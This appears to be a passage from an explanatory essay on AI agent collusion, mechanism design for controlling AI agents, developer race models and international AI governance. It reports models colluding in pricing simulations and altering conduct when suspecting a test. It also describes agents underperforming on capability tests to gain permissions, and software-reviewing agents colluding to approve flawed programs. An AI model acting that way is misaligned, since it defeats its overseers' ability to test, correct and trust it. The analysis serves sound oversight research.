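Knowing about the test can also push behavior in either direction. Opus 4.8 sometimes colluded because it thought the simulation allowed collusion, and sometimes refused because it suspected the simulation would punish it. In the single-player test, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, recalled details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints were traps, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and ranked twelfth. Good conduct by a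 model that suspects traps would be weak evidence of how it would behave in deployment, as would bad conduct by a model that thinks nothing is at stake.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to the rates. Finding 9 cartels in 12 simulations does not show that three-quarters of real pricing agents would form one. Comparisons within a single simulation, such as fines against a written ban or visible prices against hidden ones, are more reliable because the agents in both conditions had similar evidence that they were in a test. These comparisons could still mislead if a notice about fines makes a model more likely to treat the experiment as a test of obedience.

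The instruction to maximize profit is fairly realistic, since a firm that buys a pricing agent will usually want it to do that. High prices in the pricing experiments also didn't depend on any agent deciding to break the law. Bichler and colleagues' sellers couldn't email each other, but the information they could see was enough to move prices from one end of the range to the other. The simulations mostly leave out the other restraints on a firm, such as lawyers, managers who review prices and customers who complain publicly.

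Evidence from real markets is still thin. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI systems invent businesses and compete for real profits, but the businesses it lists include a site with four sales and a loss of $177, too small for collusion with a rival to be worthwhile. Larger firms have begun to use the technology, and Delta Air Lines has said that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares. Keppo and colleagues note that such uses are too recent to have produced much public data. Bichler and colleagues propose that firms keep records of the model version, its instructions, the market data it saw, each price it recommended and any human override. With those records, an investigator could rerun an agent's decisions with its rivals' prices hidden and see whether it would have charged less.

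## Who could set and enforce rules for advanced AI

An investigator can rerun an agent's decisions only if someone has the power to demand the records. Companies have that power over the AI agents they run, but nobody has it over rival AI developers in different countries or over the governments that might regulate them.

### A company and its own agents

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers a rule-setter who doesn't know what its AI agents want or what they can do. An agent can hide an ability but can't fake one, so a low score on a hacking test may come from an agent that lacks the skill or from one that failed on purpose.

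If the company restricts agents that pass a test, a strong agent has a reason to underperform on it. It could pretend to be weak, receive broad permissions and then use its hidden skill. To prevent this, a good mechanism must make it worthwhile for the agent both to report its ability honestly and to follow instructions afterward.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle still holds. The company therefore only needs to consider rules under which it asks each agent about its preferences and abilities and tells it what to do, and each agent does best by answering honestly and obeying.

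### Agents that check each other

One way to keep agents honest is to score each agent's report against the others'. The numbers in one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples fit a case in which two agents review software before its release. Half of all programs are safe, and when a program has a flaw, exactly one agent finds it. The company wants both agents to approve safe programs and reject flawed ones, but each agent always prefers to approve.

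An agent that finds a flaw knows that the other found nothing. An agent that finds nothing believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing either. The company pays each agent according to both reports:

| | Other reports no flaw | Other reports a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent reports no flaw | 7 | 1 |
| Agent reports a flaw | 9 | −9 |

An agent that found nothing expects 5 from saying so and 3 from inventing a flaw. An agent that found a flaw gets 9 for reporting it and 7 for hiding it. Honest reporting yields 2 more in both cases, even though the company never examines the software itself. The company also deducts whatever an agent gains from approving, and allows only the action the reports call for.

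Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can produce any behavior the agents are capable of. But the company has to know what each possible type of agent believes about the others, and no two types can hold the same beliefs. If two types' beliefs are similar, the rewards have to be huge. Suppose one type thinks there is a 50% chance that the other agent found nothing, and another type thinks the chance is 51%. To outweigh a gain of 1 from lying, the company would have to multiply its basic scoring formula by 5,000.

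Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. Suppose A always reports no flaw and B always reports a flaw. A gets 1 and would get −9 by switching, while B gets 9 and would get 7 by switching. Neither gains by changing alone, but the company rejects every program, including the safe ones.

The agents could also agree to always report no flaw. Each would then get 7, compared with an average of 6 for honesty, and the company would approve every flawed program. Either agent could get 9 by breaking the deal, so something would have to stop them from doing so. Bergemann and colleagues leave deterring collusion to future work.

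### Rewards that depend on disagreement

Another of their mechanisms penalizes two agents for the gap between their actions. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, but A prefers to answer 2 too high and B prefers to answer 2 too low. Each loses the square of its distance from its preferred answer. Without a penalty, they answer 12 and 8. If the company also penalizes each agent by 4.5 times the square of the gap between their answers, they answer 10.2 and 9.8. The company can bring both answers as close to 10 as it likes by increasing the penalty.

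The company needs to know that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are. Bergemann and colleagues give a more general formula for other known relationships between opposing biases. If both agents prefer to answer 2 too high, they both answer 12, the gap is zero, and the charge has no effect. This is a serious limitation, since agents that one company trained on similar data may well share a bias.

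Both mechanisms assume that giving rewards uses no resources, and the scoring method also assumes that rewards have no upper limit. These assumptions are most plausible during training, when a reward is a number that the developer can multiply at will. They are less plausible once an agent is at work, especially if training has left it with goals other than reward. The company can then offer or withhold permissions, but it can't increase them 5,000-fold.

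The rule-setter also has to keep its word. Suppose a company promises not to retrain agents that admit to a dangerous skill. Once an agent admits to one, the company will be tempted to retrain it anyway, and an agent that foresees this has a reason to stay silent. Like the advertising auctioneers, the company may also have its own interests. If it is racing a rival, it may release an agent before finishing the checks.

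### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

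Take two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, so each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. What happens depends on what they know:

- **Nothing about anyone's capability:** Both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but would then succeed only 90% of the time, so its overall chance of success would fall slightly.
- **Only their own capability:** Each sets its safety at half its capability. Weak teams take the largest risks, and the more capable team wins.
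- **Everyone's capability:** The leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, it can't be any safer than 0.2, because its rival could then overtake it by taking almost no precautions.

The formulas give these chances of disaster, all with *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
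| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, more information can increase the risk in the model. Ignorance of every team's capability, including one's own, is always safest, though it helps little when there are five teams. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and cutting safety gives a large advantage.

Real developers know a lot about their rivals' capability, partly because public leaderboards show how close they are. But the model only covers information about capability. Information about precautions could have the opposite effect, because teams need it to enforce an agreement. When everyone's capability is public, the more capable team wins anyway, so if both teams could commit to full safety, the leader would be better off and the other team no worse off. The model therefore describes failure under default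 rules and leaves open whether someone could enforce better ones.

### Binding commitments

If no authority can enforce rules on the agents, they may be able to commit themselves to agreements. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) discusses two countries that dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100, one country has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each country 20. On average, the stronger country would get 40 from a war and the weaker one 20. If they instead drew lots with the same odds, they would get 60 and 40 on average. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the territory and fight instead. Clifton thinks advanced AI may change how well agents can make commitments that others believe.

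The ability to make binding commitments can also be dangerous. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Each driver wants to do this first, and if both do it at once, they crash. AI systems could likewise rush to commit themselves to carrying out threats. Clifton notes that transparency has mixed effects. Close monitoring can expose such a commitment before it is complete, but transparency can also make the commitment effective, because it only influences the other side if they can see it.

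### Agents that read each other's code

Software can make a commitment depend on what the other side has committed to. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines players who submit programs that can read each other before choosing an action. In the game with the star rating, both sellers could submit the same program, which acts honestly if the other seller's program is identical to it, and games the rating otherwise.

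If both sellers do this, both are honest and earn 3. A seller who submits any other program faces a rival that games, and so earns at most 2. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium even though the sellers play only once and nobody fines them. Tennenholtz proves a version of the folk theorem for such programs, so they can also support unequal outcomes, including one in which A games a third of the time and B is always honest.

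The program is fragile, because an extra space in one copy would make both sellers game. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with programs that cooperate only if they find a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, ensures that two such programs can find their proofs even if their code differs, although the reasoning seems circular.

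*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two of these programs meet, they run nested simulations until one simulation cooperates at once, and then both programs cooperate. A seller who always games against this program earns 2.1 on average, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

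AI developers probably can't use any of this soon. A modern AI system consists largely of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them how it will behave. Developers also treat those numbers as trade secrets. Each side would also have to know that the program it read is the one that will run, and that the program's owner can't override the result. Somebody trustworthy may have to operate the computer, so part of the need for a rule-setter would remain.

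If the technique worked, it would also help agents collude. Suppose the two software reviewers submit programs that report no flaw when paired with an identical copy and report a flaw otherwise. An agent that broke the deal would then get at most 1 instead of 7. Agents that can read each other's code could therefore defeat the company's scoring method.

### Rule-setters compete too

Governments can regulate the developers in their territory, but they also compete with each other. A government with strict rules may worry that its developers will leave or that another country will get ahead. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, argues that international coordination is "close to impossible" for now because the US and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation. It advises governments to prepare for an AI crisis that might break the deadlock.

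In the race model, if teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Two governments with an enmity of 1 are then exactly as dangerous as five companies with an enmity of 0.4. This suggests that moving the problem from companies to governments would help only if greater enmity didn't cancel out the benefit of having fewer competitors.

But governments can also inspect, tax and restrict trade, and they have sometimes policed each other with no one above them, much as Ostrom's villagers did. The best example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every UN member has joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of these chemicals.

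The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions made joining the better choice once enough others had joined. Monitoring worked too. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

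The Montreal Protocol, which cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals, shows that competition between rule-setters does not always defeat cooperation. But the incentives were unusually favorable. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if no other country made them. A government that slows its AI developers alone may fear losing to a rival. Cheating on AI rules would also be harder to detect, because scientists can measure a gas in the air but not what a data center is training.

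Arms control is probably a closer comparison, since Clifton notes that scholars often model arms races as a prisoner's dilemma. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large weapons program. The US and the Soviet Union allowed inspections under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and destroyed 2,692 missiles. That treaty lasted until 2019, when the US withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. Rivals can keep an agreement for decades if they can check each other's compliance, but no one can force them to stay in it.

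### AI agreements in late 2026

At a summit in Washington in September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. The US had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

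An incident channel between two governments can prevent miscoordination, such as one side mistaking an accident for an attack. It does little about the race to develop advanced AI, because it gives neither government a way to inspect the other's developers or a reason to slow its own.

Britain wants to go further when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The proposed Manchester Compact has four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026):

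- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The independent checks would supply some of the monitoring that successful treaties have needed. The race model suggests being careful about what developers disclose, because reports about precautions could make an agreement easier to enforce, while reports about capability could speed up the race. The compact is still only a proposal, and the announcement includes no penalties for countries that ignore it.

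Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is a little like Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only if the other does, but governments can't read each other's intentions the way that program reads code. If they all wait, none of them will act. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the effort needs both the US and China. Without them, standards could split into one set led by the G7 group of rich democracies and another led by China, which Chan and Alden call fragmentation.

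The European Union already has binding rules for general-purpose models in its AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. If it thought the chance of that fine was one in three, the expected penalty would be €500 million, which may not deter it if it expects to gain far more from winning the AI race.

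Losing access to the European market could be a bigger threat, and it pressures foreign companies without their governments' consent, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions pressured countries outside the treaty. But the Act exempts military systems and, in general, research on models that aren't yet on the market. A developer's most advanced internal models may therefore be beyond the Commission's reach during the race.
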